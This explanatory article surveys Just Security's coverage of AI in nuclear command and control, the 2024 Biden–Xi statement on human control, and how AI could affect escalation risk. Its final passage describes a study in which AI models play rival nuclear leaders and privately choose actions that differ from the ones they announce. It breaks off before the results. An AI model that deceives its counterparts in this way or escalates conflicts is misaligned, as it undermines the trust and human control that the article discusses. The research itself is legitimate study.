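# Just Security on AI, nuclear command and control, and escalation risk

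## What is Just Security, and what has it published on AI and nuclear weapons?

Just Security, launched in 2013, is an online journal of law and national security policy at New York University School of Law. Ryan Goodman, an NYU law professor who co-founded it, edits it with Tess Bridgeman. It has been based at the law school's Reiss Center on Law and Security since 2018, according to NYU Law's *Broadening the Conversation*. Goodman is also a faculty co-director of the centre, but the centre's *Just Security* page describes the journal as editorially independent. Contributors include former officials, academics and civil society lawyers. Under the site's disclaimer, which the repository Policy Commons reproduces, all views are "attributable to their individual authors writing in their personal capacity only". This applies to the editors' articles too, so Just Security has no position of its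 own on AI in nuclear command.

In January 2025 Bridgeman and Goodman announced an Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies Initiative, and by November 2026 Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page listed 397 articles under that tag. The journal also publishes regularly on nuclear weapons, with 100 articles under a separate tag. It has published very little on the two together, mostly a sentence or two at a time in articles on broader subjects. Those sentences are hard to assess without some idea of how a nuclear decision is made and where software might play a part in it.

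### The stages of a nuclear decision

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, sensors, networks and procedures that detect an attack, inform leaders, and authenticate and carry their orders to nuclear forces. The United States is modernising its system, which is partly why AI in NC3 has become a practical question. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) describes this modernisation as long overdue. The US process for retaliating has four stages: warning, assessment, the president's decision, and transmission of the order. Other nuclear-armed states have different arrangements, and most publish less about them.

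Warning comes from satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines shortly after launch, and then from ground radars that track the missiles in flight. Intelligence from the days before an attack also counts as warning, such as signs that submarines are leaving port or mobile launchers are dispersing from their garrisons. Machine learning suits this stage fairly well because the work mostly involves finding a few significant signals in large amounts of imagery and sensor readings.

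Officers then have to assess whether the attack is real, how large it is, and what the missiles are aimed at. They compare satellite data with radar data because two different kinds of sensor are unlikely to make the same mistake at once. Software could combine those feeds with other intelligence, estimate the probability of an attack, or estimate what the adversary intends. Estimating intent is much harder than recognising a rocket plume, but people use "AI in early warning" for both.

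In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. A land-based missile from Russia takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine close to the coast can take less than half that. Some of that time is needed to detect and assess the attack and to carry out an order. By common estimates, the president has about ten minutes left to hear a briefing, consult advisers and choose among prepared options, one of which is to wait. During those minutes, AI could summarise the situation, rank the options or predict how the other side would respond to each. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes commanders under pressure receiving algorithm-generated menus of responses.

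After choosing, the president proves his or her identity with a code. A military command centre then sends a short encrypted message to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers, who check that it is authentic before they act. The obvious uses of AI at this stage are routine, such as routing messages around damaged links and watching the network for intruders. These uses matter because a late order, or a false one that passes for genuine, would be disastrous.

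### AI that launches and AI that informs

None of the uses above lets a machine decide whether to launch. A system that did so would have to go from detecting an attack to transmitting the launch order with no person in between. The Soviet Union came closest with Perimeter, a Cold War system designed to guarantee retaliation even if a first strike had killed the leadership. By most accounts, a small crew of officers in a bunker still had to send the final command.

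Public discussion has tended to concentrate on this case. *Left of Launch*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, criticises this focus and places the real applications in four areas, all well before any decision to launch: security and defence; intelligence and warning; modelling, simulation and data analysis; and logistics and maintenance. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, likewise find that the Pentagon is adopting AI for planning, intelligence analysis and NC3 cybersecurity.

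Much of this is decision support, meaning software that gathers, ranks or summarises information, or proposes options, for a person who then decides. Its risks vary widely. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) offers a usable test: a lower-risk application has small stakes, leaves time for human review, has clear criteria for judging its output, and can be isolated if it fails. It is also one that commercial firms already pursue, and the damage can be limited if it goes wrong. Software that schedules maintenance on a bomber passes easily. Software that estimates whether an attack is under way, for a president to read while the missiles are in the air, fails at least on stakes and time, even though it launches nothing.

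"Human in the loop" means that a process cannot go forward without a person's action. The Biden administration used the phrase in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the document that sets out US nuclear policy. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, the phrase has historically meant in nuclear practice that people check and analysed information from the command system, deal with technical faults, and make the launch decision. Someone thinking only of the launch decision can call a system human-in-the-loop even if software does all of the checking and analysis. "Human control", the expression Presidents Biden and Xi used in November 2024, is broader. It refers to the principle that a person, not a machine, decides whether to use nuclear weapons, without specifying the arrangements.

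Strategic stability, another recurring term in this literature, is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for new weapons. AI can affect it even without a role in launch orders. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, says that AI can speed up decisions and improve strategic warning and targeting, but that it could also threaten deterrence because it brings new vulnerabilities and uncertainty.

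### The coverage, by date

At least three Just Security articles explicitly connect AI to nuclear weapons, but none is mainly about that connection. Two are about AI policy under President Trump and together contain three sentences on nuclear weapons. The third is about arms control and mentions AI three times. Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence Archive*, which lists the journal's articles and podcasts on AI from 2020 to November 2026, contains no title about nuclear weapons. The closest is Ben Vagle's "Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap" (October 2026), which uses the missile gap as a metaphor. The article disputes the idea that pacing AI development in the United States would let China win an AI race.

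Of 52 headlines under Just Security's *Nuclear Weapons* tag, dating from late 2020 onwards, none mentions AI. Many are about Iran. Others cover Russian threats, the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and compensation for the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested nuclear bombs.

Until the end of 2024, contributors wrote about military AI issues closely related to nuclear weapons, but the titles and short summaries of these pieces do not mention such weapons. Gavin Wilde's "The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions" (October 2023) deals with signalling and perception in the era of AI, and its title comes closer to the problem of escalation than any other in the archive. In May 2024, Arthur Holland Michel wrote about uncertainties, assumptions and biases in military AI.

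Just Security published several more pieces around the second international summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in September 2024. Tobias Vestner and Simon Cleobury previewed the summit as a forum that could start diplomacy and norm-making. Brianna Rosen, a senior fellow at the journal, then discussed the summit on its podcast. The episode's title includes the words "Strategic Risks of AI", so it is the podcast episode most likely to touch on nuclear matters. Two weeks later Rosen and Bridgeman published an article on putting principles for military AI into practice. In October a group of experts assessed the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum on AI, which directed how US security agencies should use the technology.

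Rosen's "The AI Presidency", of 16 December 2024, is the first of the three articles to address nuclear issues explicitly. Rosen mainly argues that Trump's return would change American AI policy less abruptly than many people feared, but that protectionism and unilateral action could leave the United States isolated. In two sentences, Rosen notes that Biden and Xi had agreed to keep human control of AI in the nuclear domain. Rosen lists this agreement among the outgoing administration's diplomatic efforts, alongside an AI safety summit and a declaration on military AI, but does not explain what it requires.

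A week later, the same series on technology policy ran Scott Singer's "Trump's Balancing Act with China on Frontier AI Policy." Singer argues that Trump's taste for deals might produce an understanding with China on the most advanced AI models, though that looked unlikely. He cites the Biden–Xi statement as a precedent in only one sentence, but it matters somewhat to his argument because it is his one example of the two governments coordinating at a high level on a shared worry about AI security.

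Frank Rose's *The Future of Arms Control*, from mid-2025, says by far the most about nuclear weapons. Rose, who became Assistant Secretary of State for Arms Control in 2014, regards the existing arms control regime as effectively dead. He proposes a looser successor that would include China, rely more on political agreements than on binding treaties, and put stability ahead of warhead counts. He uses "stability" to mean keeping down the risk of miscalculation, escalation or accidental use, which is broader than the textbook sense of strategic stability given above. He discusses AI mainly in one item in his list of proposals. There he writes that AI, along with cyber and space systems, increasingly shapes "the context in which nuclear decisions are made", so future agreements must consider its effects on command, control and early warning. He does not say which uses worry him or what an agreement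 should forbid. Still, the item concerns AI that informs decisions, and it comes closer to addressing the stages of a decision than the sentences by Rosen and Singer in the other two articles, which concern only who decides.

After Rose, contributors returned to military AI in general. Two pieces from October 2025 bear indirectly on nuclear decisions. Caroline Baxter warned that generative AI in government offices could weaken the critical thinking of national security professionals, and Lena Trabucco argued that real control over autonomous weapons depends on human judgment at every point from design to operation. Neither piece extends its argument to NC3, and the extension is substantial because a president with ten minutes to decide is in a different position from an analyst at a desk or a drone operator.

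The journal published more on military AI in 2026, much of it in response to events. Vestner and Cleobury covered the third REAIM summit in February, and in March Zena Assaad criticised the hype about AI there, which she said did not match how armed forces use the technology. Later that month Chris Rogers argued that the war with Iran and the public break between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic were signs of an imbalance in military AI and a reason to develop AI that protects civilians. In July Noah Tan examined the Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons, and Vestner and Cleobury described new United Nations discussions on the subject. In November Oona Hathaway, Max Pushkin and Kegan Strawn drew up questions for Congress about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

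Most of that list concerns conventional war, which is probably to be expected of a law journal. The law of armed conflict has detailed rules on who may be a target and what precautions an attacker must take, and AI targeting systems are already in use. AI in nuclear command raises questions about deterrence, engineering and crisis psychology, and specialists in those fields tend to publish elsewhere. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, wrote a Just Security article with Kevin Frazier in July 2025 on rethinking the global AI race. But he published his warning that AI across the nuclear enterprise may give leaders false confidence in what they know two months later in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

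## What did Biden and Xi agree in November 2024?

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, alongside the annual summit of Pacific economies (APEC), with two months of Biden's term left. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), which covers their agreement on nuclear weapons in that one sentence. The sentence does not mention AI. Its connection to AI comes from its place in the paragraph, between a sentence on AI safety and one on developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Journalists made the connection explicit, as in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024).

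China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), the next morning. Its sentence on nuclear weapons differs from the American one only in using "stressed" instead of "affirmed", but the account omits the American lines on the risks of AI systems and on military AI. A few hours later the ministry released a spokesperson's summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes both missing lines and uses "affirmed", so the earlier omissions don't show that Beijing accepted only the nuclear point. Xinhua, the state news agency, went a little further than either government in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), which uses the phrase "human control, instead of AI".

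Each government wrote up the meeting separately, and the agreement is whatever the two accounts have in common. Neither president signed a joint document. The accounts do not define "human control" or "decision", and they include no way for either side to inspect the other's systems and no penalty for a breach. Legally, the agreement is a political statement, which either government could drop without violating a treaty.

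In the White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. He was worried about a longer-term danger, that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might fail to agree on "basically anything in those spaces". He called the agreed sentence a basic principle to build on. He classed it as nuclear risk reduction, which helps states avoid mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control, which deals with how many weapons a state has and where it puts them. Asked about next steps, he said they would be up to China.

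### Where the wording came from

The Western nuclear powers had made the same promise two years earlier, in broader terms. In June 2022 Britain's defence ministry said that British nuclear weapons would remain under human political control however it used AI in its strategic systems. That summer the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, committing to keep human control and involvement in all "actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 similarly promised to keep a human in the loop for those actions, and it covered decisions to stop using nuclear weapons as well as decisions to start.

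The Lima text omits the words "informing and executing." The 2022 commitments cover the warning and assessment that reach a president, the decision itself, and the transmission of the order. The Lima sentence, read literally, covers only the decision. The United States had not given up its broader commitment, but it shared only the narrower one with China.

American officials had been asking for a Chinese commitment for some time. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly invited China and Russia to match the Western statements. China had already called for weapon systems to stay under human control in a 2021 position paper, without singling out nuclear weapons. It was warier on nuclear matters. It has long argued that the United States and Russia should move first on arms control because their arsenals are much larger, and it presents its pledge never to use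 nuclear weapons first as its own main contribution. In July 2024 it suspended official arms control talks with Washington in protest at US arms sales to Taiwan.

In September 2024, China declined to endorse the document from the REAIM summit on military AI in Seoul. A reporter in Lima raised this with Sullivan, describing the document as a deal against using AI in nuclear launches, and asked what had changed in Beijing. Sullivan replied that the reporter would have to ask the Chinese. The reporter assumed that China had objected to the nuclear provision, but the document was a wide-ranging set of principles for military AI, so China may have objected to another part of it or to the forum itself.

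Meanwhile, the two countries were discussing AI through an official channel and an unofficial one. The official channel began at Woodside, California, in November 2023, when Biden and Xi agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. The unofficial channel began in 2019, when the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) started bringing together American and Chinese experts, some of them former officials, to discuss AI in national security. Brookings has continued this work, and its *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American and a Chinese view of acceptable uses side by side. Such meetings let each side test wording before a government has to commit to it. It is plausible that they influenced the Lima sentence, though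 neither government's account of the Lima meeting mentions them.

The last step came about three weeks before Lima, when Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* calls the document, at nearly 40 pages, by far the most comprehensive statement of US strategy on AI and national security up to that time. The nuclear rule is in a companion framework published the same day. It forbids US agencies to use AI in a way that removes the human in the loop from actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decision. Biden had already imposed a stricter rule on his own government than the one he and Xi affirmed in Lima, so the Lima statement required no new US concession and added only China's endorsement.

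### Was Lima the first time?

Brianna Rosen's "The AI Presidency", published in Just Security on 16 December 2024, gives a different history, in which Lima was the second of two agreements. Rosen writes that the Biden administration held its first formal talks with China on AI governance, "with President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreeing" to keep human control of AI in the nuclear domain, and that the two leaders "reiterated this agreement" in November.

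Press reports from Lima describe only one agreement. According to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), China had never made the statement before. Nover also writes in *China says no to AI-powered nukes* that the two powers agreed "for the first time".

The official record supports the reporters. According to the White House account of the Woodside summit, the leaders agreed to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks. The account does not mention nuclear weapons. When a reporter in Lima asked whether China's position had moved, Sullivan, who was in a position to know, replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." He also said it was the first time the United States and China had made the statement. The only formal talks between the two summits were held in Geneva between officials, and neither government announced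 a nuclear understanding afterwards. Diplomats presumably settled the Lima wording before the leaders met, so a private agreement may have existed for days or weeks, but that is normal before a summit and would not mean the leaders were repeating an earlier statement.

So "reiterated" is an understandable mistake. Shortly before the Woodside meeting, the *South China Morning Post* reported that Biden and Xi were about to pledge not to use AI in controlling nuclear warheads. They made no such pledge, but the story circulated widely. The Lima readouts also often use "reiterated" about other subjects, such as the principles guiding the relationship.

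Rosen's paraphrase also differs from the official text in scope, which may matter more. "Human control of AI in the nuclear domain" would cover early-warning software, planning tools and anything else with a nuclear use, whereas the presidents affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A reader who knew the agreement only from her article would think China had accepted much more than it did. These differences do little to weaken the article's wider argument.

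### From Lima to Shenzhen

When a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the statement after taking office, he said, "No, obviously not." In the defence authorisation act that Biden signed in December 2024, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. This helped preserve the principle in the US, but it has no bearing on whether Washington and Beijing would go on talking.

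Rosen expected little from those talks. Writing in Just Security a month before the inauguration, she predicted that Trump would take an even harder line than Biden on China over AI, expand export controls on AI technology and close the gaps that had let China get round them. She thought "limited cooperation" was still possible, and her test for it was the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, which both countries were expected to attend. By that test they did not cooperate, because the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed.

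Her forecast looks less secure over a longer period. The two governments returned to the subject in 2026 through meetings between Trump and Xi. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* reports that the two leaders agreed in Beijing in May to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In July, news emerged that officials would meet in September, before Xi's visit to the United States, to discuss the risks of frontier models. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first such dialogue under the Trump administration.

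The two governments gave the dialogue different names at the September summit. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and also announced a communication channel for "SI incidents". According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said that both sides had agreed to use the new term. But the Chinese State Council's version, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, uses "AI" throughout. The two texts otherwise agree closely, as the two Lima accounts did, and both provide for another exchange in the autumn.

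Some commentators compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but the sentences in the announcement that set up the dialogue and the channel do not mention nuclear weapons. Berkowitz also points out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. It is not clear whether a false alarm from an AI system in a warning centre would justify using it.

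Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting APEC. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he described the agreement in three ways: humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and no major military operation should start unless a human is involved.

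These are not equivalent. The first covers every military decision, while the other two cover only major ones, without defining "major". In the first, the machine also makes the decision with a person somehow involved, whereas in the Lima sentence people control the decision. Bessent was speaking off the cuff on television, so it would be unfair to read his words as closely as a treaty. But China's account of the meeting does not mention an agreement on military AI, so there is no Chinese wording to compare with his. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That is compatible with what Bessent described, but it is a statement by Xi about AI in general and does not mention military decisions.

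The same Chinese account repeatedly refers to a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" and an action plan for building one. Beijing is using the phrase for the whole relationship, including trade and drug enforcement. This could easily mislead readers who know "strategic stability" from the nuclear literature, where it concerns the incentives to strike first.

If Bessent's account is right, the Shenzhen agreement is much broader than the one in Lima, because it covers major military actions, which include any use of a nuclear weapon. It is also much weaker evidence of what China accepts. It rests on the recollection of one American official, who runs the Treasury rather than the Pentagon, while the Lima agreement is recorded in matching sentences from both governments. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither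 side has explained how the Shenzhen agreement would work. The American side, at least, showed little appetite for formal rules at the meeting, which Euronews (2026) reported under the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*.

Competition over AI has continued alongside the talks, though not quite as Rosen foresaw. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Rosen had expected Trump to close this sort of gap. But the US also lets China buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, under licence. Bessent maintained that the rivalry would not affect the agreement on military AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects them to take up the unfinished business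 of tariff cuts and the two countries' trade truce.

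## How could AI make nuclear escalation more or less likely?

Just Security's contributors have written more about the AI race than about escalation. In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle argues that worries about losing that race misread Beijing's capabilities. The argument is not about nuclear weapons, though its title refers to a Cold War myth about them. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, when the reverse was true. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), that myth and an earlier one about bombers contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis.

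A mistaken belief in an AI gap could do similar harm. SIPRI warns that fear of being left behind may push a state to integrate AI more deeply. The belief would also be harder to correct than the missile gap, which American spy satellites disproved in 1961 by photographing Soviet launch sites. AI Frontiers notes that outsiders can estimate a rival's data centre capacity but not much else about its AI. Racing might lead a government to adopt AI in a hurry, but whether that makes escalation more likely depends on what the software does in a crisis and what the other side believes it can do.

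### False and misread warnings

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the warning false and reported a malfunction instead of an attack. The system used no machine learning, but Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, uses the case to ask what machine learning would change. Too few nuclear attacks have occurred to train a warning system on real examples, so engineers would have to use simulated ones, and the system might fail on anything the simulations left out. An adversary, or a third party hoping to start a war between two others, might also feed it false signals.

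Even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms when real attacks are very rare. Suppose a hypothetical system reviews 1,000 ambiguous events a year, wrongly labels 0.1% of them as attacks, and never misses a real attack. If the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, the system will raise about one false alarm a year and one true alarm every thousand years, so only about 0.1% of its alarms will be real.

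A second sensor with the same error rate helps enormously if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Both will then be wrong about the same event only once in a thousand years, which is as often as a real attack comes, so an alarm from both is real about half the time. But if one AI model interprets both feeds, a gap in its training could make it misread the satellite image and the radar track together. Very little of this overlap is enough to undo the gain:

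| Illustrative arrangement | False alarms per year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 | about 0.1% |
| Two sensors, independent errors | 0.001 | about 50% |
| Two sensors, 10% of errors shared | 0.1 | about 1% |
| Two sensors, all errors shared | 1 | about 0.1% |

Officers also have background knowledge that isn't in the sensor data. By his own later account, Petrov doubted the alarm partly because it showed only five missiles, too few for a real first strike. In a crisis, such knowledge can instead make an alarm more believable. If commanders put the chance of attack in a given week at 1 in 100, and ambiguous events arrive at their usual rate, a single-sensor alarm that week has about a one-in-three chance of being real. That is far harder to dismiss than a one-in-a-thousand chance, although the alarm is still more likely to be false.

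Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the software issues a warning, but it may then miss a real attack. SIPRI lists both false negatives and false positives among the risks of relying more heavily on AI.

### Less time to decide

People often conflate the claim that AI-enabled weapons leave a defender less time to respond with the claim that AI lets a government make its own decisions faster.

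AI Frontiers argues that boost-glide weapons such as Russia's Avangard, which are launched by rocket and then manoeuvre through the atmosphere towards their target, can steer around sensors and defences and so cut a decision window of roughly 15 to 30 minutes to under ten. It adds that people under such pressure tend to fix on the first ideas raised. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, many of the most dangerous options came up in the early days, and there was time to discard them. The point about psychology is persuasive, but the one about AI is less so, because much of the lost time comes from the weapon's low flight path, which hides it from ground radar for longer whatever software steers it. Infrared satellites can still see the rocket launch, so a country that has them loses time to confirm the attack more than it loses the first warning.

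Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Science wrote that AI could shorten American nuclear decision-making from "the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less". *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes them in its report on a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies. The figure is a forecast about a rival's system, and a president whose briefing is ready in 90 seconds can still spend the remaining minutes thinking. But a Chinese planner who believes the forecast may conclude that China has to be able to react just as fast.

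If both sides did speed up, there might be no time for anyone to catch a mistake. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) compares this with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. The market recovered, but a city would not recover from a nuclear strike.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In 1983, an officer with this bias in Petrov's position would have reported the same alarm up the chain of command. Horowitz expects the problem to change over a technology's life. Early on, during a period of hype, people overestimate a system and stop looking for errors. Later, they can trust it less than it deserves. With enough experience, their expectations should match its performance.

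That account fits nuclear warning less well than it fits tools that people use every day and whose mistakes they see. In the example above, two independent sensors both give the same false alarm once in a thousand years, so an officer could work with such a system for a whole career and never see it fail. Exercises can simulate a failure, but the officers taking part usually know it is an exercise.

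The bias can affect people at any stage where software chooses what they see. The Arms Control Association's September 2026 editorial on AI and the balance of terror says that militaries want AI to process more information faster for what the Pentagon calls "decision advantage", and warns that the tools may distort both the information and the choices people consider. Faster processing may not even help. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing systems can amplify human blind spots and overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis. These are reasoned predictions, and no public record shows how a warning crew or a president behaves with such a tool in a real nuclear alert.

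### Fear for the second-strike force

A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes how, during the Cold War, either superpower could expect to be destroyed in return if it attacked the other. A guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast explained that such a force also limits how far others can coerce a state in peacetime, because anyone who threatens a nuclear power's territory or the survival of its regime risks nuclear escalation. A government that loses confidence in its second-strike force therefore has much to worry about even if nobody is planning to attack.

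AI could undermine that confidence by finding weapons that the force depends on hiding. Software that combines satellite images, radar and intercepted signals might pick out and track mobile launchers among thousands of ordinary vehicles. The Chinese studies discuss this danger at length. Stanciuc reports that China has about 620 warheads, compared with roughly 1,800 deployed by each of the United States and Russia, and that Chinese military researchers fear American AI will help find and strike China's missiles. China has dispersed its forces, built about 320 silos in its northern deserts and, in July 2026, test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine. It is also testing AI to help its own missiles evade defences.

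The 2026 war with Iran gives the fear some basis. US drones loitered over areas where Iranian crews were hiding missiles and tried to destroy them before they could fire, with AI helping to sort the targets. An attacker would also have to hunt hidden launchers to disarm a nuclear state, so a Chinese planner could conclude from the campaign that AI might be used this way against China's nuclear forces, even though AI Frontiers cites it to show that armed forces want AI for conventional rather than nuclear war. Disarming a nuclear state is still much harder than harassing missile crews. Destroying 95 of 100 launchers would be a success in a conventional war, but a nuclear attacker would still face retaliation from the remaining five.

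Using AI to hunt for conventional weapons can also be dangerous because it can lead to inadvertent escalation, in which one side deliberately does something it doesn't expect the other to see as escalatory. Suppose that in a war over Taiwan the United States used AI to track Chinese mobile missiles with conventional warheads, and the search also located nuclear ones. Washington might see this as ordinary warfare, while Beijing might think the United States was preparing a disarming strike and raise its nuclear alert level. Schwartz and Horowitz cite surveys of 85 experts from around the world, a large majority of whom thought that emerging technologies such as AI raise the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation.

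Horowitz's theory centres on a state's confidence in its second-strike force. The more secure a state feels, the less reason it has to take chances with AI in its nuclear systems. An insecure state has more reason to shorten its procedures or automate parts of them, which brings back the problems of false warning and lost time. He admits it is too early to test this. If he is right, each side's beliefs about the other's AI matter at least as much as what that AI can do.

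### Why AI might lower the risk

Better software could also have helped Petrov. If AI distinguished sunlight on clouds from rocket plumes more reliably, crews would see fewer false alarms and could trust the remaining alarms more. *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of Schwartz and Horowitz's study (2025), sets out the argument that more accurate and timely warning gives leaders more time to consider a response. A president who learns of a launch or gets a clear assessment two minutes sooner has two more minutes to decide. The later version adds that AI could search a country's own command network for weaknesses, and that better data processing would help less against an adversary with a small arsenal, since there is less data to sort.

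These benefits are plausible, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* identifies others in predictive maintenance and operational planning. However, the gain from better warning depends on having independent checks. In the illustrative figures, halving a single sensor's error rate raises the chance that an alarm is real only from 0.1% to 0.2%, so adding a second check that fails for different reasons helps far more than making the first one more accurate.

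AI Frontiers argues that leaders will never let AI decide whether to launch a nuclear strike. It says politicians are too confident in themselves to let an AI choose even a Supreme Court nominee, and autocrats like handing over power even less. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to order a launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers believes this reluctance is why Biden and Xi found it so easy to make their 2024 statement on human control. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast had talked to several former heads of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, and said they were also adamant about keeping a human in the loop.

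The argument is strong on launch authority, though a military is unlikely to publish its most secret nuclear requirements in a request for proposals. It is weaker on automation bias, because a president who would never obey a computer may still act on an account of events that computers helped assemble, without knowing which parts came from them. AI Frontiers still argues that arms racing, miscalculation and faster weapons are making people more likely to start a nuclear war.

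Horowitz adds that militaries are often conservative about new technology, so the dangers of AI might make them more careful about where they use it.

### Threats that a machine carries out

A few strategists want to automate retaliation itself. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a system like the Soviet Perimeter. If such a system guaranteed retaliation, an enemy would gain nothing from a surprise attack on the capital, and leaders would feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning.

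Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, worry about an aggressor using the same device. Nuclear threats in support of conquest are usually hard to believe, because carrying them out would invite retaliation and be close to suicidal. The usual comparison is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, if the other can still swerve. Handing the launch decision to a computer is a similar way to commit to a threat, because a computer doesn't fear the consequences.

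Three survey experiments in Britain tested this. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin makes the final decision to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian early-warning systems detect a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the arrangement.

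In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one randomly assigned version. Schwartz and Horowitz found that those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher. The share strongly opposed to crossing Putin's line rose from 10.9% to 20%. Still, 42% to 47% supported crossing it, depending on the version. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, automation did not significantly increase how threatening people found Russia or their support for military spending.

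That first test used strong wording, saying outright that a computer "rather than Putin" would decide. The second experiment dropped the phrase and surveyed about 1,060 people. The third tested both versions on 117 Members of Parliament. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the evidence across all three as "somewhat inconsistent", though each gave some support to the idea that automation makes threats more credible or more effective. Members of the public also saw a greater risk of accidental launch from an automated system, but the MPs did not.

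The results show why an aggressor might be tempted to make this threat more clearly than they predict how a crisis would go. Survey respondents face no consequences for their answers, and a real government would seldom get such firm confirmation that the system was switched on. An aggressor would also have to accept the risk of false alarms. The system in the scenario launches on a warning signal, so a single misreading could start a war, even though the threat was meant to let the aggressor win without fighting.

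### The King's College simulations

The best-known evidence on how AI models themselves handle a nuclear crisis comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline written into the scenario.

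On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an action, and then privately chose its actual action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at once. They chose from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war, and saw descriptions of the options but no numbers. Occasionally the program replaced a choice with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew.

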